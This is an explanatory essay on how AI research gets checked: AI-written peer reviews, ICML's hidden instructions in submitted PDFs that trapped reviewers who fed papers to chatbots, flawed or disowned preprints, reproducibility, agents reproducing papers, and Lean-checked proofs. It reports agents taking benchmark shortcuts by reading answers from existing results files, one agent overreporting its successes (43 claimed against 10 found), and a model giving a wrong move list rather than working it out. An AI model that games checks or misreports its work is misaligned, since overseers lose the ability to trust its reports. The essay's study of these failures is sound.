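Since 2021, reviewers have gained AI tools that can write a whole review in seconds. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed the roughly 76,000 reviews submitted for ICLR's 2026 conference. It estimated that AI had written about 16,000 of them (21 percent) entirely, and found signs of AI use in more than half.

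Pangram tested its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and reports that it labeled none as fully AI-written and about one in a thousand as lightly edited by AI. If those error rates held in 2025, false positives would hardly affect the 21 percent figure. But Pangram was testing its own product, and reviewers may have picked up phrases from chatbots since 2022. The detector could also have missed AI text that reviewers had reworded.

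ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR explained that its organisers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chair when both classified a review as entirely AI-written. The area chair then judged whether the review was good. The organisers did not penalise reviewers based on the detectors alone, because they didn't trust them enough and didn't want to punish someone who had used AI to polish a sound judgment. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor reviews lose their place in future years.

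An AI-written review can identify a real flaw that a tired volunteer misses. Reliance on the same few models by several reviewers of one paper may be a greater risk than poor individual reviews. Human reviewers disagree partly because they notice different things. If three reviewers paste a paper into the same chatbot, they may agree more and all overlook the same error. The extra agreement would look like an improvement in another two-committee experiment, because such experiments measure how often reviewers agree, not whether they are right.

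In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers. One banned AI entirely, while the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their writing. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that told any language model reading them to include particular phrases in its review. When those phrases appeared in reviews by people who had agreed to the ban, ICML rejected the roughly 500 papers that had been submitted on the condition that these people serve as reviewers.

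The trap caught only reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole file and left the telltale phrases in its answer, so the true number of violations was probably higher. The resulting rejections had nothing to do with the quality of the papers, so an ICML 2026 rejection may not be a judgment on the research. The rejections also affected co-authors who may not have known what their colleague was doing.

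Authors use the same tools, which sometimes invent references. GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection, checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and reported at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, about 1 percent. The organisers responded that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is true, but looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks a reviewer can make, and each of these papers had several reviewers. They may have skipped harder checks too.

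Before making its 2026 decisions, ICLR checked submissions for invented references, a kind of error that ordinary reviewers had been letting through. A program compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases and a web search. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a title into English, so at least three people examined every paper with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected the papers confirmed to contain invented references and let their authors appeal. These papers were among the 779, about 4 percent of submissions, that ICLR rejected for breaking rules.

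In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS tested whether AI can help with reviewing. It randomly assigned each paper given to a participating reviewer to one of three conditions. The reviewer either worked without AI, could consult a language model inside OpenReview with little guidance, or could consult the model with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which condition had produced them.

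The random assignment helps because reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. But only reviewers and authors who agreed could take part, and people who volunteer for a study in which the organisers record every exchange with the model may use it more carefully than others. Another limitation is that area chairs judge the quality of the review, and a well-written review can still miss a false result.

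### Is it worth waiting for?

Researchers have good reason not to wait for peer review, because the verdict depends heavily on chance and the delay is long compared with a model's useful life. Some of the best evidence for the main claim about R1 came from laboratories that tried the method themselves. If those laboratories had waited for the *Nature* paper, Tunstall would have had less evidence to consider as a referee.

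The case for peer review is that referees can ask for information only the developer has, and a journal can make publication depend on the answers. Although anyone with enough computing power could have tested R1 for jailbreaks, only DeepSeek could say how many problems R1 was trained on, how long the processors ran, and how the filter in its app worked. Tunstall told Scientific American that without a norm of sharing much of this process, it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks. Conference verdicts are noisy, but that doesn't weaken this argument much, because a disclosure remains useful even if other referees would have rejected the paper.

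How much information referees can get depends on the company. DeepSeek wanted a paper in *Nature* but still withheld most of its training data, and a company content with a blog post never faces referees' questions. Conference reviewers have less leverage than the referees of a closely watched journal article. They review several papers in a few weeks and may not read beyond the nine pages of main text.

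A researcher deciding whether to try a new training method therefore gains little by waiting for a conference to accept the paper. They will usually learn more by reading the preprint closely and looking for independent attempts to repeat the work. Someone deciding whether to offer R1 to the public had much more to gain from the reviewed version, especially the jailbreak results and DeepSeek's advice to add a filter. But they needed that information in January, when the weights came out, and review could have supplied it in time only if DeepSeek had sought review before the release.

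## What happens when an unreviewed result is wrong?

Other laboratories tried the training method in DeepSeek's preprint within months, and their results supported its main claim. But MIT disowned a student's preprint from the same period, on AI in a company laboratory, about six months after it appeared, when it was already widely known. Critics found mistakes in another preprint from that period, Apple's paper on the limits of reasoning models, within about a week.

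### A company study nobody could check

Toner-Rodgers (2024), then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that a large US company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. The tool proposed recipes for new compounds, and the scientists chose which ones to make and test. The company reportedly introduced it in three waves from May 2022 and assigned teams to the waves at random. The experiment looked unusually good because random assignment would have allowed a fair comparison between scientists who had the tool and similar scientists still waiting for it.

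According to the preprint, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, patent filings rose by 39 percent, and product prototypes using the new materials rose by 17 percent. It also reported that the most productive tenth of scientists increased their output by 81 percent while the bottom third gained little, and that 82 percent became less satisfied with their work. Toner-Rodgers presented the study as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development.

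The preprint did not name the company. It thanked Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, for their guidance, and both praised the work publicly. Autor told the Wall Street Journal he was "floored", according to *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. Futurism reported that the Journal, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the findings. The study also seems to have reached the US Congress's research staff, because Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report on generative AI at work, dated 27 March 2025, among its documents on the case.

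By then Acemoglu and Autor had changed their minds. They explained in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that they had grown concerned about the study's validity and had alerted the university, which conducted a confidential review in early February. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not explain what was wrong with the data and cited student privacy law for keeping the review's outcome secret. It added that the author was no longer at MIT.

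MIT told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper, because it understood that only an author could make that request. When no request followed, MIT wrote to arXiv itself. It also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. arXiv then removed the preprint, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note that The Atlantic added to its podcast episode about the study. The preprint had listed an MIT approval number for its survey of the scientists.

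The announcement came more than three months after the review, and the congressional report came out in between. Confidentiality protects a student who may have done nothing wrong, but in this case it also meant readers could keep citing a study that its best-known supporters no longer trusted.

Removing the preprint did not correct everything others had written about it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who had discussed the study on a technology blog, added a postscript about MIT's statement, but such corrections depend on each writer going back to an old article. MIT's statement removes one piece of evidence that AI tools speed up materials research, but it does not show that they fail to do so.

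### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers, who worked at Apple, could make harder by adding pieces. Most of the later argument was about two of them:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
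- **River Crossing:** Several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

A program checked each list of moves and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal. The models solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

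Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran some of the tests within days and pointed out a basic mistake. According to the main text of Apple's paper, the boat held three people in all the larger River Crossing puzzles. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size, so the models had failed a task with no solution. Lawsen (2025) made the same objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A reader of Chan's post replied that Apple's appendix seemed to imply a larger boat, and Chan agreed that the wording was ambiguous and added a clarification.

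Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that these puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They don't say outright that the original versions were unsolvable.

Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. Models write in tokens, short chunks of text, and each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten. Apple let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models write at most 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen also considered a limit of 100,000.

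| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A full solution for 13 disks exceeds the 64,000-token limit but fits within the higher one, while a solution for 15 disks exceeds both. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12. But a lack of space can't explain why accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the answer fits easily, or why the first mistake on the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255.

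Chan suggested that the models were declining to do the work. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a full solution would be too long, described the correct method, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working it out. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether length was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Gemini still struggled with about eight or more disks, so the length of the answers is only part of the explanation.

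Small slips may account for much of the rest. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time. Its chances of finishing the five-disk and eight-disk puzzles without a mistake are:

0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73

0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08

The model's success rate drops from 73 to 8 percent even though it is no worse at any single move. Lawsen made a similar calculation for tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they switched off the randomness in how it picks words, and slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. Random word choice is therefore not the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

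In Apple's remaining River Crossing result, performance mostly collapsed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. The collapse seems to depend on the model and the wording. Gemini did well with two-person boats, the kind Apple used for three pairs, but much worse with four and five pairs in a three-person boat. It also solved a 100-pair puzzle, but with a four-person boat, which makes even large puzzles easy. Chan noticed that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when it was given a familiar name, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals".

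The critics also disputed what a failure on these puzzles means. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. Chan argued that recognising when to write a program is a sign of intelligence, and that a person asked for 1,023 moves would write one too. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, but Apple measured only how well models from early 2025 carried out long procedures by hand, which is a much narrower ability than reasoning in general.

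Lawsen's paper had its own problems. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of it, and Lawsen had meant it as a joke. But it went viral as a serious rebuttal. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, defended Apple's findings and called the rebuttal "error-ridden". An early version assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, so they would run out of space at six or seven disks, which would explain the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the paper. According to an account quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, a researcher later told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality.

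### Why the MIT study took longer

Apple's critics needed little help from Apple because the paper included the prompts and the puzzle rules, and anyone could get access to the same models or similar ones. Earlier mathematical work had established which River Crossing puzzles have solutions. Shojaee and colleagues did not publish everything, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate Apple's success rates from its charts, but they could run the puzzles themselves. Other readers could also check the critics' claims, as they did with Lawsen's token count and Chan's account of the boat.

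Outside readers could not repeat any part of the MIT study's analysis because they did not have the company's name, its records or its AI tool. A sceptical reader might have found the effects suspiciously large, but an unusual company could have produced them. Acemoglu and Autor, who knew the author, took their doubts to MIT, which had the authority to investigate.

The journal's referees might not have done better. They could have asked for more information, as DeepSeek's referees did, but the author would have supplied the answers.

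Openness explains only part of the contrast. A careful reader could spot the main mistakes in Apple's paper because they were in the design of its tests, whereas MIT's concern was with the data. Apple's conclusion had also provoked people with the skills to test it. Many preprints with public materials probably contain errors that nobody has looked for.

Companies often have good reasons to keep their records private, and some questions about AI at work can't be studied without those records. Readers can still give a study based on them less weight until someone other than its author has examined the data.

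### Preprints in front of regulators

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington collected public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. These comments cited research articles 4,451 times, and 1,867 of those citations (41.9 percent) were to articles that were still preprints on the day the comment was submitted. Companies, universities and civil society groups did not differ reliably in how much they relied on preprints.

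The citations covered 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5 percent) later passed peer review. That share will rise, because many of the others were recent and may still be under review.

Even the eventual share would not show how much of this evidence is sound. Tran and colleagues explicitly avoid treating peer review as a measure of quality. The MIT study, Apple's paper and DeepSeek's January preprint would each count as one preprint in a tally like theirs. Yet MIT has no confidence in its former student's data, Apple's paper combined informative tests with impossible ones, and other laboratories had supported DeepSeek's main claim before *Nature* published it. Peer review also depends partly on chance, so a paper may remain a preprint because of which reviewers it happened to get.

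An agency would learn more by asking who wrote the research and whether anyone else could check it. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 percent of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Still, a company that cites its own preprint offers evidence that no referee or independent author has vouched for.

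Agencies also receive material that has been checked less than preprints. Businesses cited roughly six websites for every research article, and a website can be anything from a technical report to a company blog post. The study can't show whether any of these sources influenced a regulator, or whether commenters cited papers to endorse or criticise them.

### arXiv's new rules

Language models have made it easy to produce text that looks like research, and arXiv has responded with stricter rules. On 31 October 2025, it announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider surveys, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library.

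arXiv's reason was volume. It wrote that generative AI had made papers without new research results "fast and easy to write", and that computer science had seen an especially large rise in submissions. Aaron Tay, in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, quotes its complaint that many of the papers were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Nazarovets (2026), in *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure*, argues that AI can most easily imitate descriptive reviews that follow a template. A moderator who spends about a minute on each paper can hardly tell a thoughtful survey from a fluent list, so arXiv now leaves that judgment to reviewers elsewhere.

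The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers, and 404 Media had to correct a story that suggested it covered them. It would not have stopped the MIT or Apple preprints, because both reported new research.

Requiring position papers to pass peer review before release slows down people with an urgent argument about AI policy or safety. Suppose a researcher sees a flaw in a proposed regulation and writes a position paper about it, with no new experiment. A conference takes months to reach a decision, and one rejection could push acceptance to the following year. By then, the agency may have stopped taking comments. Reviewers may also reject the paper because they disagree with it. Some authors might add a small experiment just so that their argument counts as research.

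Authors can still publish such a paper elsewhere at once, on a blog or in a university repository such as the one Stanford Libraries offers Stanford researchers. But it then misses the readers who follow arXiv, and people without a university affiliation have fewer alternatives. The rule is also strictest on papers that readers can often judge for themselves. They can weigh an argument about regulation by reading it, but they couldn't check the data behind the MIT study that way. arXiv, though, needs someone to read all those arguments before it posts them.

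On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for papers containing "incontrovertible evidence" that their authors did not check what a language model wrote, 404 Media reported. His examples include invented references, a chatbot's offer to make changes left in the text, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. In his view, such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv bans the authors for a year and then accepts their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

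Researchers may still use AI to draft, edit or analyse. According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it. Dietterich set out the policy on X and in an interview with *Nature*, not on a formal arXiv page, as Tay noted. The Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* sums up one reaction.

The ban mainly catches carelessness. Someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references can still post made-up results, and a moderator is unlikely to notice. Banned authors can also post elsewhere. Nazarovets describes a preprint server launched in 2025 that welcomes papers written and reviewed by AI. For researchers who want to stay on arXiv, the condition that follows the year-long ban may matter more than the ban itself, because they could no longer use arXiv to share results before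 peer review, and Dietterich gave no end date for this restriction.

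## Can outsiders reproduce a published result?

Apple's critics could find the mistakes in its puzzle tests because they could run the puzzles themselves. For other papers, how much outsiders can check depends on what the authors released and which part of the claim is in doubt.

Suppose another team wants to check the four researchers' paper, which reports that a short extra round of training makes a language model refuse dangerous requests more often. The simplest check is a reproduction, in which the team downloads the researchers' code and reruns it to see whether it produces the numbers in the paper. The team could also attempt a replication by writing its own training program from the paper's description. If refusals rise again, a bug in the original code probably didn't cause the effect. The team would have to test separately whether the extra training also works on another company's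 model or on requests in Swahili.

| Check | What outsiders need | What a matching result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | Code, data, software versions, random seeds, and either the weights or the computing power to train again | Misreported numbers |
| Rebuild the method from the paper | A complete description, data and computing power | An effect caused by a bug in the original code |
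| Test the finding elsewhere | The method and new data, models or tasks | An effect limited to one dataset or model |

A random seed is the starting number from which a program generates its random choices, such as a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Different seeds produce somewhat different models, and even the same seed may not give identical results on other hardware. A second team therefore needs to know how much the original results varied from run to run. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) points out that not all papers report this.

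Researchers also disagree about what "reproducibility" means. The European Conference on Information Retrieval's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* uses the term for work by a different team with a different experimental setup, while some researchers make no distinction between reproduction and replication, so two studies that report the share of "reproducible" papers may have measured different things.

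### What authors leave out

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for the materials behind 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running programs and reading the results. The agent fully classified 687 papers. Of these, 33 percent came with code, data and weights, and 44 percent came without weights, so an outsider would have to retrain the model. Another 13 percent had no code. The rest either depended on materials the agent couldn't get or had no experiments to repeat.

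Weights were therefore the item most often missing. Missing weights matter little if training takes an hour on one processor, but authors often don't state how much computing an experiment needs. When Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 papers for closer study, they could take the amount of computing directly from only 20 and had to estimate it for the rest.

Estimates of how many papers release code vary widely, partly because researchers look in different places. *Paper2Code* (2025) searched the abstracts of conference papers for links to GitHub, the main website for sharing code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied five machine learning and computer vision conferences.

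| Study | Papers | What counted as released code | Share with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paper2Code* | Three conferences, 2024 | A GitHub link in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Five conferences, 2021–2025 | Publicly accessible code | 40–50%, depending on the conference |
| Coakley and colleagues | Five conferences, 2024 | Open code documented in the paper | 69% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 sample | Code the agent could access, including in supplements | 77% |

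The 19.5 percent figure is certainly too low, because many authors put the link elsewhere in the paper. The 77 percent figure may be too high for the conference as a whole, because Salunkhe and colleagues sampled only papers that were also on arXiv, and the agent couldn't classify almost a third of the sample.

Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that code sharing fell markedly in 2025 at all five conferences they studied. At ICLR and at CVPR, a computer vision conference, the fall began in 2023. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that authors withhold code because they have no time to tidy it, the person who wrote it has left, or a company wants to protect it.

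Released code may also fail to run. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested 100 packages of code and data from the International Conference on Software Engineering, where researchers should be better than most at releasing working code. Forty ran, 24 ran partly and 36 didn't run at all. A study cited in *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) found that more than half of the packages from nearly 300 machine learning papers at security conferences failed to run.

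Users often report reproducibility problems on GitHub. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 such reports about 1,149 papers, or about 9 percent of the 12,686 papers it started from. That percentage isn't a failure rate, because many of the reports concern a few heavily used programs, and papers without reports may have code that nobody has tried to run.

Coakley and colleagues went a step further and estimated how many papers would reproduce. They borrowed success rates from an earlier study, in which researchers reproduced 86 percent of papers with code and data and 33 percent of papers with data only. In 2024, 64 percent of papers had both and another 27 percent had only open data:

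0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation gives 28 percent for 2014. But the 86 percent comes from six successes in seven attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Coakley and colleagues also assume that the rates stayed constant for a decade. The estimate of 64 percent is therefore rough, though the rise in sharing is well supported.

### When a rerun repeats the mistake

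Even a perfect rerun won't reveal an error built into the experiment. One of the most common is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes the model look better than it is.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model can answer 60 percent of questions it has never seen. By accident, 200 of the test questions are also in its training data, and it gets 95 percent of those right. Its score is:

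(800 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.67

The paper reports 67 percent, and anyone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same result. A team that wrote 1,000 new questions would get about 60 percent.

Leakage can happen without copied questions. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe researchers who stop training when the test score looks best, or who train several versions and report the one with the highest test score. If ten versions would each answer 60 percent of all possible questions correctly, chance alone would move each one's score on a 200-question test up or down by about 3.5 percentage points. The best of the ten will typically score about 65 percent, even though it is no better than the others, if the versions make independent mistakes.

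Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan drew wide attention to the problem with *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found reports of leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models seemed far better than a decades-old statistical method, but most of the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

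Leakage is harder to rule out for language models because their training data include much of the web, where test questions circulate. DeepSeek's filter for R1, for example, missed rephrased questions. An outsider with the training data could search for them, but an outsider with only the weights usually does best to write new questions.

### When the model changes or disappears

A study of a closed model becomes harder to check over time because the developer controls the model. The developer can replace it without changing the product name, rewrite its hidden instructions, add a filter that blocks some replies, or retire it.

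Suppose a team reports in May that a chatbot helped with 8 percent of dangerous requests, and a second team sends the same requests in November and gets 3 percent. The first team may have miscounted, or the developer may have retrained the model or added a filter. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. If the May version is no longer available, the second team can't tell these explanations apart. With an open-weight model, the team could download the May version and repeat the test, even years later.

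Authors can reduce the problem by naming the exact version they tested, which helps until the developer withdraws it. They can also publish every reply so that others can count the refusals again, though nobody could try new requests on a withdrawn model. When most of the studies Gabashvili examined came out, the model they tested already had a successor, so many readers will have little time to repeat such a study before the old version is withdrawn.

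Cost is another obstacle. Salunkhe and colleagues left out papers whose experiments need paid or closed APIs, so their results don't measure how well outsiders can reproduce research on the most widely used commercial models.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

Repeating someone else's experiment is slow and rarely earns much credit, so researchers have tried giving the work to AI agents. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can get a paper's existing code working and answer questions about the output. It contains 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. On the hardest of its three levels, the agent receives the code, the data and a short introductory file, but no instructions for running the experiment.

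The developers' agent solved 60 percent of the easiest tasks in 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the same agent program with newer models on the hardest level. The agent scored 35.6 percent with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.7 percent with DeepSeek's R1.

By mid-2026 agents had essentially solved CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 15 tasks at the hardest level, such as wrong answers in the marking key, and shortcuts in 20. For example, an agent could sometimes read the answer in an existing results file without running anything. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 got every task right, and several other agents missed only one.

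The score depended heavily on the program used to run the model. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of the tasks when run in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, but 51.3 percent when run in the agent program that came with the benchmark.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce 20 papers with or without an agent's help. The agents cut the measured time by more than half. The true reduction is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the work was done, while everyone with an agent finished.

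These results cover favourable cases. CORE-Bench took its papers from Code Ocean, a website that hosts research code in a form that already runs, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a bias toward reproducible work. The benchmark therefore shows that agents can rerun working code, but not how they cope with the broken or missing code that outsiders often face.

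*PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, sets a much harder task. Agents must replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference by writing the code from scratch, without seeing the authors' version. The papers' authors helped write marking schemes that break each replication into many small requirements, and a language model grades the agent's work against them. The best agent in the original test scored about 21 percent. A lighter version, described in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), grades the code without running it. *Paper2Code*'s system scored about 45 percent on that version, but code that looks right may still produce the wrong result.

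In September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues tested both abilities on 100 newer papers from NeurIPS. For each paper, they chose the cheapest experiment that supports the main claim and fixed in advance how close an agent had to come to the published number. One target was 79.42 percent accuracy in classifying satellite images. The agents got whatever the authors had released and enough computing time for the experiment.

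The best of the four agents reproduced 41 percent of the papers that came with code, data and weights. The best rate was 27 percent when the agents had to train the model again and 15 percent when they had to write the code themselves. Attempts cost about $12 on average, or $66 per confirmed success, counting the failures.

An attempt takes few resources, but most attempts fail, often because of the agent's mistakes. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, it ran the wrong experiment. Failed runs used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average, so more processors would probably not have helped much.

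The agents' own reports were unreliable too. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but a separate language model that checked its logs and output found only 10. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, undercounted, reporting 19 successes when the checker found 27. The checker usually agreed with human graders but made some mistakes.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and those would probably do better. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the strongest agents worked without the original code and still matched more than 40 percent of the numbers in social science papers exactly after rounding. Salunkhe and colleagues also did not have people attempt the same 100 papers, so nobody knows how many a skilled person could reproduce. In 2019, Edward Raff reported that he had tried to rebuild 255 machine learning papers without the authors'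 code and succeeded with 162, or 63.5 percent. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85 percent, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues.

For now, an agent's success at reproducing a result is much more informative than its failure. If the logs show that the agent ran the right experiment and got the published number, the result has real support. A failure may mean that the paper is wrong, but it may also mean that the agent stopped too early.

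### Checking a whole conference

In summer 2026 Hugging Face organised an effort to check that year's ICML papers with coding agents. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 public records of their attempts over 19 days, covering 2,226 papers. A language model then judged each record.

The judge found that at least one claim was confirmed in 51 percent of the papers and that 266 papers, about 12 percent, were fully reproduced. In 23 percent, at least one claim was contradicted or in dispute. Many other attempts were inconclusive because materials were missing or participants tested the method only at a small scale.

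Some of the problems participants found were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory, and an evaluation distorted by filler symbols in the input. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections.

Other accusations were wrong, and the organisers rechecked every claimed refutation. A participant who analysed the records on Hugging Face found 405 claims that one attempt had confirmed and another had refuted, with the same language model judging both. Such disagreements are useful if someone investigates them, but they also show that a single automated verdict should be treated as weak evidence. Abid concludes that people still have to supervise the agents, especially to spot flawed assumptions and interpret results that emerge only in long runs.

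Conferences have also started to reward careful reproductions by people. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched at ICLR in 2018, became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. Its organisers explain in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that reproductions do badly when judged on novelty, the field's usual standard, because they introduce no new method or record score. They promise to value a well-documented failure to reproduce as highly as a confirmation.

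NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a paper first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and concern work that appeared in 2025 or later. NeurIPS's reproducibility track accepted 16 papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December (Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, 2026). ICLR alone accepted thousands of papers in 2026. Careful human reproduction will therefore reach only a tiny fraction of the field, so the choice of which papers to check matters a good deal.

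### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the AI results that outsiders can check most thoroughly. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can download the files and repeat the check without trusting the author or knowing how the proof was found.

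On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply but only for a short time. OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day and published both versions on 26 October, according to Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews. A computer had therefore checked the proof a week before the public could read it, whereas AI papers are usually published before their results are checked.

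OpenAI also published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that day, again with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. It held that for n variables, every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, even if it is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Anthropic refuted it separately in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). These gave readers further ways to confirm and understand the result.

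A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement means what the authors say it means, as Popular AI (2026) stressed in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* For instance, to state a theorem about 3-SAT in Lean, someone has to define what counts as a step. If the definition let a program do an enormous calculation in one step, Lean's kernel could accept the proof as correct even though the theorem was worthless.

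Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a release whose index lists the twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each. To check the translation, a reader can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

Readers also need to know which results the Lean proof covers. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) points out that the six accompanying papers go further than the Lean proof and state that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The same caution applies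 to the large set of papers that OpenAI released in early October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

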